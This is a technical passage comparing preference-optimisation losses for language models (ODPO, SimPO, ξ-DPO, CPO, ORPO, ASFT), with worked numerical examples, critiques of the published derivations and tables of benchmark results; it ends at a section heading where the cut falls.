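Suppose response a is preferred to b, and b to c. If the offset comes from per-response terms, the offsets for a over b and b over c must add up to the offset for a over c. The table shows this test with rewards of 4, 2 and 1.

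| Offset | a over b | b over c | a over c | First two minus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference of logged rewards | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Log of reward difference | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two offsets only change the reference, while the last two have an effect that DPO can't reproduce. The logarithm of the reward difference passes the test only when the product of the two smaller reward differences equals their sum.

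Reweighting π_ref by exp(r/β) gives the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, which is the policy that ideal RLHF would produce. ODPO with the raw reward difference (the first row) is therefore DPO with that policy as its reference. Training normally still starts from the SFT model, so the initial logit is −Δ instead of 0.

Amini and colleagues compared the first three offsets in an ablation on the sentiment task, and all three beat plain DPO. Models trained with the logged difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the raw difference needed a KL divergence of about 1. The difference of logged rewards fell in between. The logged difference was the most efficient, and it is the only one of the three that does more than change the reference model. However, the offsets also differ in size and sign, which might explain the result instead.

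#### The Opal procedure

The three-response test is a version of one in Opal, the procedure that produces Gaikwad's canonical forms. A loss has a canonical form only if it meets three conditions:

- Every added term is a difference of per-response scores.
- The weight depends only on the prompt, not on the particular pair.
- The link function is strictly monotone.

If all three conditions hold, Opal outputs a canonical form in which the scores sum to zero over the responses, so adding a constant to every score can't make identical losses look different. Otherwise it outputs a counterexample. For instance, GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rescales rewards within each batch, fails the second condition. In Gaikwad's example, the gap between the same two responses is 2.0 in a batch of two but about 0.89 in a batch of four.

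For the first condition, Opal adds up the gaps around a cycle, from a to b, b to c and c back to a. Per-response scores cancel, so a nonzero total shows that the condition fails. ODPO isn't one of the 33 methods Gaikwad classifies, but it clearly meets the second and third conditions, so it passes if the offset is the reward difference and fails if the offset is the logarithm of that difference.

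#### Datasets without cycles

A cycle can reveal a difference between two losses only if the training data contain one. With a single pair per prompt, setting φ(y_w) = Δ and φ(y_l) = 0 absorbs any offset at all. Khorasani and colleagues checked two human-labelled datasets that record preference strength. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had just one distinct pair, and the remaining prompt had two pairs with no response in common. In HelpSteer3, offsets based on preference strength were impossible to absorb for only 12 of 22,756 prompts. (These counts leave out one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.)

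On such data, ODPO's training loss is almost exactly a DPO loss, whatever the offset, but this equivalence requires an artificial reference. The reference favours the chosen responses because they were chosen, so nobody could construct it before seeing the labels, and it wouldn't apply to new responses. No such reference exists if the same pair appears with opposite labels, because it would have to favour each response over the other.

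### SimPO's constant offset

SimPO uses the same offset, γ, for every pair. Its loss, −log σ(βM − γ), depends only on M, the gap between the policy's average log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the running example has a logit of 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 and a loss of 0.913. M would have to be 0.5 for the logit to reach zero.

The gradient weight is 0.60, compared with 0.43 for DPO. Because the loss divides by length, it raises the log-probability of the 40-token chosen response with a coefficient of 0.60 × 2/40 = 0.03 and lowers that of the 20-token rejected response with a coefficient of 0.60 × 2/20 = 0.06. With DPO at β = 0.1, both coefficients are 0.043.

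Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, repeat an argument that γ stands in for the reference model. They write a version of DPO with averages in place of sums and observe that it becomes SimPO if

γ = β × (average log-probability of y_w under π_ref − average log-probability of y_l under π_ref)

This equation can't hold for every pair among three ranked responses, because the right-hand side is a difference of per-response terms and γ is constant. In the running example, the right-hand side is 2 × (−1.25 + 1.45) = 0.4, not 1. At most, γ can approximate a typical value of the right-hand side.

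Gaikwad classifies SimPO by its averaged score, without γ. Treating γ as an added term would make SimPO fail Opal's first condition, but SimPO passes if γ counts as part of the link, which is possible because log(1 + exp(γ − u)) is a monotone function of u. However, Gaikwad's argument that the link can't affect preference orderings assumes that a monotone function preserves the sign of the gap. Subtracting γ can change that sign, as in the example, where it turns 0.6 into −0.4. Gaikwad's conclusion still holds for a constant offset, as the optimum shows.

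### What a constant offset does to the optimum

Suppose a share p of labels favours one response and the rest favour the other. Write u for the logit before subtracting the offset, oriented towards the majority's choice. The offset works against whichever response won, so the expected loss is

−p × log σ(u − γ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−u − γ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p × σ(γ − u) = (1 − p) × σ(γ + u). With k = p/(1 − p), this becomes a quadratic equation in exp(u), whose positive solution is

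exp(u) = ½ × ( (k − 1) × exp(γ) + √((k − 1)² × exp(2γ) + 4k) )

For p = 75%, this gives u = log 3 = 1.10 when γ = 0, as in ordinary DPO, and u = 1.78 when γ = 1. The next table compares the offset γ = 1 with an offset of 1 that comes from changing the reference model. The latter always favours the same response, so its sign flips when the label is reversed.

| Share of labels | No offset | Constant offset of 1 | Reference shifted by 1 |
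|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.20 |

A constant offset exaggerates the majority's preference, by a larger amount when the majority is strong, but never changes which response ranks first. Changing the reference adds the same amount to every logit, which can reverse a weak preference. In both cases, the fitted logit no longer equals the log-odds of the labels, so the model no longer estimates how many people prefer each response.

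A negative constant offset reduces the fitted logit, but never below half its original value. For the 75% split, the limit is 0.55.

If all the labels agree, the loss has no minimum with or without an offset, unlike IPO's squared loss, which has a finite target. The offset only changes the gradient weight, from σ(−u) to σ(γ − u). With γ = 1, the weight at u = 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and for large u it is about 2.7 times DPO's. The larger weight still affects the trained model because training stops after a finite time. In Kruzhilov's simple model, training effectively ends when the gradient falls below a tolerance. A constant offset of γ then increases the final logit by exactly γ, provided training starts.

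### Offsets that adapt to the data

A constant γ requires the same gap between two nearly identical answers as between a good answer and a useless one. Fan and colleagues argue that the best γ therefore depends on the dataset. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO on pairs with small and large quality differences. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on the small-difference pairs and lowered it from 31% to 30% on the large-difference pairs.

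However, β was 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the required gap, γ/β, fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first case but only from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. A required gap of 3 means that a typical token of the chosen response must be 20 times as probable as one of the rejected response. The experiment shows that this gap is too large, but it doesn't show that γ matters less when quality differences are large.

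#### α-DPO and ξ-DPO

α-DPO replaces SimPO's constant with an offset that varies between pairs. This requires a reference model again, and another setting, α. Kruzhilov's summary writes the loss as −log σ(u − c_α), so the gradient weight has the same form as SimPO's, with c_α in place of γ.

ξ-DPO measures the gap relative to the size of the log-probabilities. Writing a_w and a_l for the two average log-probabilities, its loss is

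LeakyReLU( ξ − (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l| )²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The gradient computation treats the denominator as a constant. In the running example, the ratio is 0.3/2.7 ≈ 0.11. With ξ = 0.35, one of the values Fan and colleagues used, the loss is about 0.057.

Multiplying through by the denominator gives a required gap of ξ × |a_w + a_l|, or 0.945 in the example. ξ-DPO therefore requires a wider gap when the policy assigns both responses low probability. Equivalently, the rejected response's average must be (1 + ξ)/(1 − ξ) times as far below zero as the chosen one's. This factor is about 2 for ξ = 0.35 and 19 for ξ = 0.9, the largest value used in the paper.

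Fan and colleagues set ξ from the starting model's ratios on the training pairs. They use the 95th percentile if the dataset was built with a strong reward model and the 99.9th if it was built with a weaker one. This is simpler than searching over β and γ, though someone still has to decide which kind of dataset it is. Reducing the percentiles to 90 and 97 lowered the AlpacaEval score by about one point.

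The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Starting model and source of preferences | SimPO | α-DPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, weaker reward model | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B, weaker reward model | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stronger reward model | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, stronger reward model | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

Both adaptive methods beat SimPO in every row, by one to three points. The choice of link mattered far more. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss pushed pairs back toward the target once they had passed it, and the score in the third row fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. An ordinary ReLU, which gives such pairs no gradient, scored 57.2%.

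#### Preference strength and a scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues base the offset on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, on a scale of 1 to 3. To check that these ratings are informative, they compared one annotator with the rest in HelpSteer3 cases where the rest agreed with each other. That annotator agreed with the others 96% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and always when they were strong.

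They also argue that some prompts lead to noisier judgements than others, for instance because the request is unclear. They therefore learn a scale q for each prompt and try it in two places. With m for the strength-based offset, the logits are

β(δ_θ − δ_ref)/q − m

(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − m)/q

In the first version, a noisier prompt requires a wider gap. In the second, the required gap stays the same, but the loss rises less steeply as the actual gap falls short of it. With m = 0.5 and q = 2, the running example has a loss of 0.883 in the first version and 0.744 in the second, compared with 0.798 when q = 1.

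For the second version, they prove that the logits for a prompt determine its scale only if no set of per-response terms can absorb the offsets, which is the same condition that separates ODPO from DPO. Almost no prompts in their data meet this condition, so they can't estimate each prompt's scale separately. They train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure each policy's implicit rewards on the prompts it hasn't seen. A small network then learns to predict q, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt.

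They compared the resulting models with DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, using a reward model as judge. The table gives win rates against DPO with 95% intervals.

| Loss | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Strength-based offset | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Strength-based offset with scale (second version) | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
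| The same, with log-ratios averaged per token | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

ODPO's lead over DPO is within the margin of error for both models, which fits its weak result on summaries. The last method does best by a wide margin, and its 8B model also wrote slightly shorter responses than DPO's. With per-token averaging but no learned scale, the 8B model won 56.6% of the time. The scale therefore seems to help mainly once the loss corrects for length, possibly because summed log-ratios vary with length, so part of the learned scale reflects length instead of noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified case with two prompts.

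These results come from a single training seed, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the older methods. The learned scale also requires training the five auxiliary policies first.

#### Yang and colleagues' inverse-probability offset

Yang and colleagues designed an offset to correct pairs where the reference favours the rejected response. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for a wide gap, γ × δ_π, to the RLHF objective. Since the derivative of log π is 1/π, the conditions for an optimum contain inverse probabilities. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the reference in those terms gives the loss

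L_CPO = −log σ( β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − γ × (1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The offset is the sum of one term for each response in the pair. Changing the reference model can't reproduce it, because that would only add a difference between per-response terms. For three ranked responses, adding the offsets for the top-middle and middle-bottom pairs and subtracting the offset for the top-bottom pair leaves twice the middle response's term, whereas offsets that were differences would leave zero.

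The formula has a problem with long responses. Both the loss and the printed algorithm use the probability of the whole response, with no length normalisation or upper limit. In the running example, 1/π_ref(y_w | x) is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. With γ = 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues used, the offset would be about 10²¹. No achievable gap could noticeably change a logit that large, so the gradient weight would be 1 for practically every pair. CPO would then raise the preferred response's log-probability and lower the other's without limit, an approach that failed when Rafailov and colleagues tried it.

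If every weight were 1, changing γ from 0.1 to 0.4 would have no effect, but the reported length-controlled AlpacaEval score was about 26% for γ of 0.10 and 0.15, and between 31% and 34% from 0.20 upwards. The experiments therefore probably used a different quantity, such as the average probability per token. In the example, that would give an offset of 0.25 × (exp(1.25) + exp(1.45)) = 1.94 and a loss of 1.82, which are reasonable values. Anyone implementing CPO from the printed formula would first need to confirm which quantity was used.

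With an ordinary reference, CPO scored 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 25.1% for DPO, and 32.6% on Arena-Hard, against 28.9%. The gap on AlpacaEval was much larger in the experiment with references trained on rejected responses, where CPO supplied the corrective offset and scored between 24% and 28%, against 15% to 17% for DPO.

Yang and colleagues derive a second loss that avoids inverse probabilities. Its sharpest form raises δ_ref to a minimum value m whenever it is lower. With m = 0, this is the same correction that Yuan and colleagues made. Yang and colleagues recommend a smooth version but give no test results for it. They did test the sharp version with m = 0, which scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. CPO's advantage therefore can't come only from removing negative offsets.

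## The odds-ratio penalty in ORPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. It uses no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed it in *ORPO* to correct a side effect of supervised fine-tuning.

### Why fine-tuning also raises rejected responses

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the OPT-350M model on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes ended up with the higher log-probability.

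The ORPO paper attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, which includes only the probability of the correct next token, with no term for the tokens of a rejected response. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the correct token's probability always lowers the total probability of the alternatives. Rejected responses probably become more likely because they share the chosen responses' dialogue format and topic, and often use similar words.

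An older technique, unlikelihood training, discourages unwanted tokens by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss for each one, where p is the token's probability. Researchers had used it, for example, to reduce repetition. Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty that treats the rejected response as the unwanted text, so that nobody has to list unwanted tokens in advance. They argue that a weak penalty is enough because fine-tuning already produces most of the desired behavior.

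### The loss

ORPO starts from the length-normalised probability of a response,

P(y) = exp( log π_θ(y | x) / |y| )

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The odds are

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

Writing P_w and P_l for the chosen and rejected responses, the full loss for one pair is

L_ORPO = −log P_w + λ × L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over tokens. The second is the odds-ratio penalty, weighted by λ, which Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. The numbers for the running example are as follows.

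| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| P | 0.301 | 0.223 | |
| Odds | 0.431 | 0.287 | |
| Log-odds | −0.842 | −1.248 | 0.406 |

The penalty is −log σ(0.406), or about 0.511. With λ = 0.1 the whole loss is 1.2 + 0.051 = 1.251.

The odds in ORPO describe a typical token. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to generate the response as not to generate it, but this would be true if P were the probability of the whole response. The chosen response has a P of 0.301, while the model's chance of producing all 40 tokens is exp(−48), or about 10⁻²¹.

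In the template of score, link, offset and likelihood term, ORPO's score is the log-odds, its link is logistic with β = 1, and its offset is zero. Dividing the loss by λ gives the penalty a weight of 1 and the likelihood term a weight of 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1.

### The gradient

The log-odds are log P − log(1 − P). If log P rises by a small amount ε, then P rises by Pε, and −log(1 − P) rises by Pε/(1 − P). The total change is ε × (1 + P/(1 − P)), which simplifies to ε/(1 − P). Combining this with the derivative of the logistic link gives

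∇L_OR = −w × ( ∇log P_w / (1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l / (1 − P_l) )

w = 1 / (1 + odds(y_w) / odds(y_l))

The weight w plays the same role as DPO's gradient weight and is 0.40 in the example.

The ORPO paper gives this gradient without the leading minus sign because its appendix differentiates log σ instead of −log σ. Gradient descent using the printed formula would make the rejected response more likely. Training software normally derives the gradient from the loss automatically, so the error probably didn't affect the experiments.

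The paper also describes the factor 1/(1 − P) as amplifying the gradient when P is low. The opposite is true:

| Average log-probability | P | 1/(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| −1.5 | 0.22 | 1.29 |
| −1.2 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 2.54 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 10.5 |

The paper's next sentence, on how adaptation to the chosen responses accelerates as their likelihood increases, does agree with the formula.

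The network converts raw token scores into probabilities. In a one-token response, raising the token's raw score raises its log-probability at a rate of 1 − P, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely. The factor 1/(1 − P) cancels this rate exactly, so the log-odds rise one for one with the raw score at any P. For longer responses, the cancellation is exact only if every token has the same probability. The penalty can therefore still act strongly on a rejected response that fine-tuning has already made likely.

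#### The effect of λ

The next table gives the push (the negative gradient of the full loss) on each response's average log-probability in the running example. The last column describes the results when Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with the same three values of λ.

| λ | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Log-probabilities during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.06 | −0.05 | Chosen rose, rejected did not fall |
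| 0.5 | +1.29 | −0.26 | Chosen rose, rejected fell |
| 1.0 | +1.57 | −0.51 | Both fell, and the gap widened |

With λ = 0.1, the push on the chosen response is about 20 times as strong as the push on the rejected one, so ORPO at this setting is mostly supervised fine-tuning. In the last row, the chosen response's log-probability fell even though a larger λ pushes it up harder. The cause must be indirect, since the gradient on the chosen response always points upwards. The two responses share the model's parameters, so an update that makes one less likely can also make the other less likely.

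This didn't happen with OPT-350M on the dialogue data. With λ = 1.0, the chosen responses became about as likely as they did under plain fine-tuning, while the rejected ones became less likely.

On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the Mistral model with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at roleplay and at questions on the humanities and sciences. Hong and colleagues suspect that a large λ fits the model too closely to the chosen responses, which helps on open-ended questions but hurts on questions with one right answer.

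### When the penalty becomes a DPO loss

Expanding the two log-odds gives

log odds ratio = (log P_w − log P_l) + log( (1 − P_l) / (1 − P_w) )

In the running example, the two parts are 0.3 and 0.106. When both probabilities are tiny, the second part is approximately P_w − P_l, which is close to zero.

Whole responses always satisfy this condition in practice. If ORPO used their total probabilities, the correction in the example would be around 10⁻¹³, and the penalty would be

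−log σ(δ_θ)

to within rounding error. This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and δ_ref = 0. Its value for the example is 18, because the summed log-probabilities favour the rejected response by that amount.

A reference gap of zero means that the reference gives both complete responses the same probability. A reference that chose every token uniformly at random would not do this for responses of different lengths. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its gap in the example would be about −207, because the chosen response is 20 tokens longer.

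But ORPO computes P from the per-token average log-probability, and P is rarely small enough for the limit to apply. It falls below 0.01 only when that average is below −4.6. Even in that range, the penalty approaches −log σ of the *averaged* gap, which is PRO's ranking term for two responses, or SimPO with β = 1 and γ = 0. It equals DPO's form only if DPO also divides by length.

At ordinary probabilities, the log odds ratio equals the gap in average log-probability multiplied by 1/(1 − P*), for some P* between P_l and P_w. The multiplier is 1.35 in the example. The penalty therefore acts like a logistic loss on average log-probabilities, with a β that is always above 1 and grows as the responses become more likely.

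Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, a study of which parts of DPO's variants improve results, turn this into a bound:

L_OR ≤ −log σ( (log P_w − log P_l) / (1 − P_l) )

In the example, the bound is 0.519, close to the true value of 0.511. The derivation assumes that the chosen response has the higher average, but the bound holds without that assumption because the log-odds are a convex function of log P. Their graph therefore lies above its tangent at the rejected response, whichever side the chosen response is on.

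They conclude that ORPO amounts to a length-normalised DPO without a reference model and with a β that depends on the context. The description is useful if one remembers that this β depends on the policy and isn't a setting. If P_l fell from 0.223 to 0.05 during training, 1/(1 − P_l) would fall from 1.29 to 1.05.

The log-odds also resemble DPO's log-ratio, with 1 − P in place of the reference probability. DPO's reference is frozen, but 1 − P shrinks as the policy makes the response more likely, and this dependence on the policy produces the extra factor in ORPO's gradient.

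### The case for odds over probability ratios

Hong and colleagues argue that the odds ratio penalizes the rejected response less harshly than the simpler probability ratio, P_w/P_l, would. To illustrate this, they drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and plotted the logarithms of both ratios. The log odds ratios were more spread out. Their theoretical standard deviation is 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the log probability ratios, which falls to 0.28 when they are multiplied by β = 0.2.

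A logistic loss becomes small only when its logit is large. The odds ratio produces a larger logit from the same two probabilities, so the argument is that training can reduce the loss without lowering the rejected response's probability as much. This matters more in one-stage training, because the model is still learning the domain and the rejected responses contain much of the vocabulary it needs.

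The size of the benefit depends on how likely the responses are. The table shows how low the rejected response's average log-probability must fall for the logit to reach 2 if the chosen response's stays fixed.

| Chosen average | P_w | Rejected average, probability ratio | Rejected average, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.02 | −6.00 | −5.98 |
| −1.2 | 0.30 | −3.20 | −2.90 |
| −0.22 | 0.80 | −2.22 | −1.05 |

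Using odds instead of probabilities makes almost no difference in the first row but a large difference in the last. Hong and colleagues drew probabilities uniformly, which makes half of them larger than 0.5 and so favours the cases where odds matter most.

Much of the difference is also just scale. A probability ratio with β = 1.18 would match the odds ratio in the second row, and one with β = 2.43 would match it in the third. But a fixed β can't reproduce the change from one row to the next.

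Hong and colleagues also trained models on UltraFeedback with each penalty. With the probability ratio, the rejected responses' log-probability quickly dropped below −4, a typical token probability of less than 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only once the model had begun to overfit. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, so the experiment supports the odds ratio at those settings but doesn't show whether retuning would have prevented the early drop with the probability ratio.

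### ASFT and the likelihood inside the penalty

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, rewrite the penalty as

L_OR = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

For the running example this is 1.2000 + 0.2525 − 0.9418 = 0.5107.

The formula can be interpreted using two independent coins that land heads with probabilities P_w and P_l. The first two terms sum to the negative log-probability that the first coin lands heads and the second lands tails. The third term is the log-probability that exactly one coin lands heads. All three terms therefore sum to the negative log-probability that the first coin landed heads, given that exactly one coin did.

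The first two terms on their own are the penalty in another method, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, developed from ORPO's log-odds. ASFT scores each response separately instead of comparing them:

L_align = −log σ(log odds(y_w)) − log σ(−log odds(y_l))

Since σ turns log-odds back into a probability, this equals −log P_w − log(1 − P_l). It is the loss of a binary classifier that labels the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. ASFT adds it to the SFT loss with a weight λ, as ORPO does with its own penalty. The full ASFT loss is therefore −(1 + λ) log P_w − λ log(1 − P_l).

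Wang and colleagues argue that losses of the Bradley–Terry type, including DPO, lower the rejected response's probability, P_l, faster than they raise the chosen response's probability, P_w. They compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to each probability. For DPO's form, the derivative for the chosen response is P_l/P_w times as large as the derivative for the rejected response, so it is smaller once P_w exceeds P_l. For ASFT, the factor is (1 − P_l)/P_w, which tends to 1 as training succeeds.

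The imbalance depends on the choice of variable, though. With respect to *log*-probabilities, DPO's two derivatives are equal and opposite, and ASFT's are unbalanced. The table shows the pushes on the average log-probabilities in the running example, with no separate SFT term.

| Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1 | 0 |
| ASFT penalty | +1 | −0.29 |
| ORPO penalty | +0.57 | −0.51 |
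| Logistic loss on averages, β = 1 | +0.43 | −0.43 |

ASFT pushes down the rejected response with a strength equal to that response's odds, so the push weakens as the response becomes less likely. If ASFT used whole-response probabilities instead of length-normalised ones, the push would be about 10⁻¹³ in the example, and ASFT would reduce to plain fine-tuning. The same change would turn ORPO's penalty into a DPO-type loss. ASFT therefore needs length normalisation to work as a preference method.

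#### ASFT as an upper bound

ORPO's penalty equals ASFT's plus the logarithm of P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w). That sum is the probability that exactly one of two independent coins lands heads, if their chances of heads are P_w and P_l. It is therefore at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's penalty never exceeds ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this result under the condition P_w + P_l ≤ 1, but it holds for any two probabilities.

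They also state that minimising the ASFT loss minimises the ORPO loss. This is true of the penalties if ASFT's can reach zero, but not when labels conflict. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the policy can give each response any value of P. ASFT's expected penalty is lowest when P is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which gives a log odds ratio of 2.77. ORPO's is lowest at a log odds ratio of 1.39, the log-odds of the annotators' preference. ORPO's expected penalty is 0.615 at ASFT's minimum and 0.500 at its own.

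#### Whether the SFT term is redundant

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that ORPO's separate SFT term may be redundant because −log P_w already appears in the penalty. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, since the third term cancels much of the likelihood term. When both probabilities are tiny, the penalty depends only on the difference between their logarithms, so raising or lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount has no effect on it.

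At ordinary probabilities the penalty responds to a common shift, but only weakly. In the running example, the pushes of +0.57 and −0.51 leave a net upward push of about 0.06, compared with 1 from the SFT term. If the labels were reversed, the net push would be about 0.09 downwards, so making both responses less likely would reduce the penalty. The penalty therefore can't replace the SFT term in keeping the chosen response likely.

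Gorbatovski and colleagues test for redundancy by moving supervised fine-tuning into a separate first stage, which improved ORPO in their experiments. The likelihood term is less necessary after that stage.

#### Adding β

They also add the scaling factor that ORPO lacks:

L_OR = −log σ( β × log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

Setting β = 1 recovers the original penalty. With β = 0.5, the running example has a logit of 0.203 and a penalty of 0.597. β changes how quickly the gradient shrinks as the odds ratio grows, whereas λ only sets the weight of the penalty relative to the SFT term. Some code libraries call λ "beta", so a published beta for ORPO could refer to either parameter.

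When SFT was run as a separate stage, the best β for ORPO was between 0.2 and 0.7 in all four chat and summarisation set-ups tested. The same β can also be added to ASFT, whose penalty remains an upper bound on ORPO's for any β, but ASFT's first term is then no longer the ordinary negative log-likelihood.

### Testing Opal's verdict on ORPO and SimPO

Gaikwad's Opal procedure, which reduces preference losses to canonical forms, puts ORPO and SimPO in the same class. This is right in one respect, because log-odds increase with P and so ORPO's penalty and SimPO rank any set of responses in the same order.

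This requires both methods to use length-normalised probabilities. Gaikwad's description of ORPO uses the probability of the whole response, so even the orderings can differ. In the running example, the rejected response ranks first by whole-response odds, while the chosen one ranks first by SimPO's averages.

Gaikwad also calls methods in the same class algebraically equivalent, and ORPO and SimPO fail that test. Compare two pairs with the same averaged gap:

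| Average log-probabilities | Averaged gap | Log odds ratio | ORPO penalty | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.198 | +0.99 | −0.36 |
| −1.2 and −1.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.418 | +0.49 | −0.42 |

SimPO's loss depends only on the averaged gap, so it is the same for both pairs for any choice of β and γ. ORPO's penalty is more than twice as large for the second pair as for the first. Changing the link function therefore cannot turn one loss into the other, because any function of the gap has the same value for both pairs.

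The verdict also conflicts with Opal's own rules, under which two losses share a canonical form only if their scores match after centring. Responses with average log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.7, −1.2 and −1.7 have evenly spaced scores under SimPO. Their log-odds, which ORPO uses, are 1.51, −0.01, −0.84 and −1.50. These are unevenly spaced, with steps of 1.52, 0.83 and 0.66, so no shift or rescaling makes the two sets equal. In Opal's terms, ORPO adds a score of −log(1 − P) that SimPO lacks, which should have put the two in different classes. The comparison also leaves out ORPO's SFT term, which dominates its gradient at the usual values of λ.

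### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues published their results in early 2024, and the comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained three base models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval version 1 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2 compares them with GPT-4's. Standard errors for version 2 are in brackets.

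| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% (0.1) |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% (0.2) |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% (0.7) |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | 71.3% | 5.0% (0.7) |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | 81.1% | 7.7% (0.8) |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% (0.9) |
| Zephyr β (7B) | 90.6% | 11.0% (1.0) |
| Mistral (7B), ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% (1.0) |
| Mistral (7B), ORPO, cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% (1.0) |

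Llama-2 Chat is Meta's RLHF-trained version of Llama-2. Zephyr β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT on a separate chat dataset and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. The comparison with Zephyr β is the closest one between ORPO and a working DPO model, and the differences on AlpacaEval 2 are within the margin of error. ORPO reached about the same level in one training stage and without the extra chat data, which is a practical advantage.

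The direct comparisons with DPO are less informative. DPO barely changed Phi-2, and Llama-2 trained with SFT and DPO produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They count this in ORPO's favour, but a problem with the training set-up seems more likely, since Zephyr shows that DPO can work on a 7B model. They trained DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In later searches on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best with lower learning rates, between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶.

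A more controlled set of experiments used OPT models of three sizes, with a separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The table gives ORPO's win rates against each alternative.

| Dataset and model size | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| Helpful and Harmless, 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| Helpful and Harmless, 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
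| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO clearly beat SFT and PPO at every model size. It lost to DPO with the smallest model and beat it with the largest on both datasets, and Hong and colleagues infer that its advantage grows with scale. Three sizes are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the reported variation comes from repeated sampling of responses, not repeated training.

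Hong and colleagues also measured how varied the models' answers were, using the similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). For Phi-2, five answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO (average similarity 0.89) than after DPO (0.80), while answers to different prompts were less alike (0.52 against 0.60). They interpret this as a sign that ORPO produces answers more specific to the instruction. The Llama-2 results show the same pattern, but the DPO model in that comparison seems to be the one whose output they could not evaluate.

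## What the added likelihood term does

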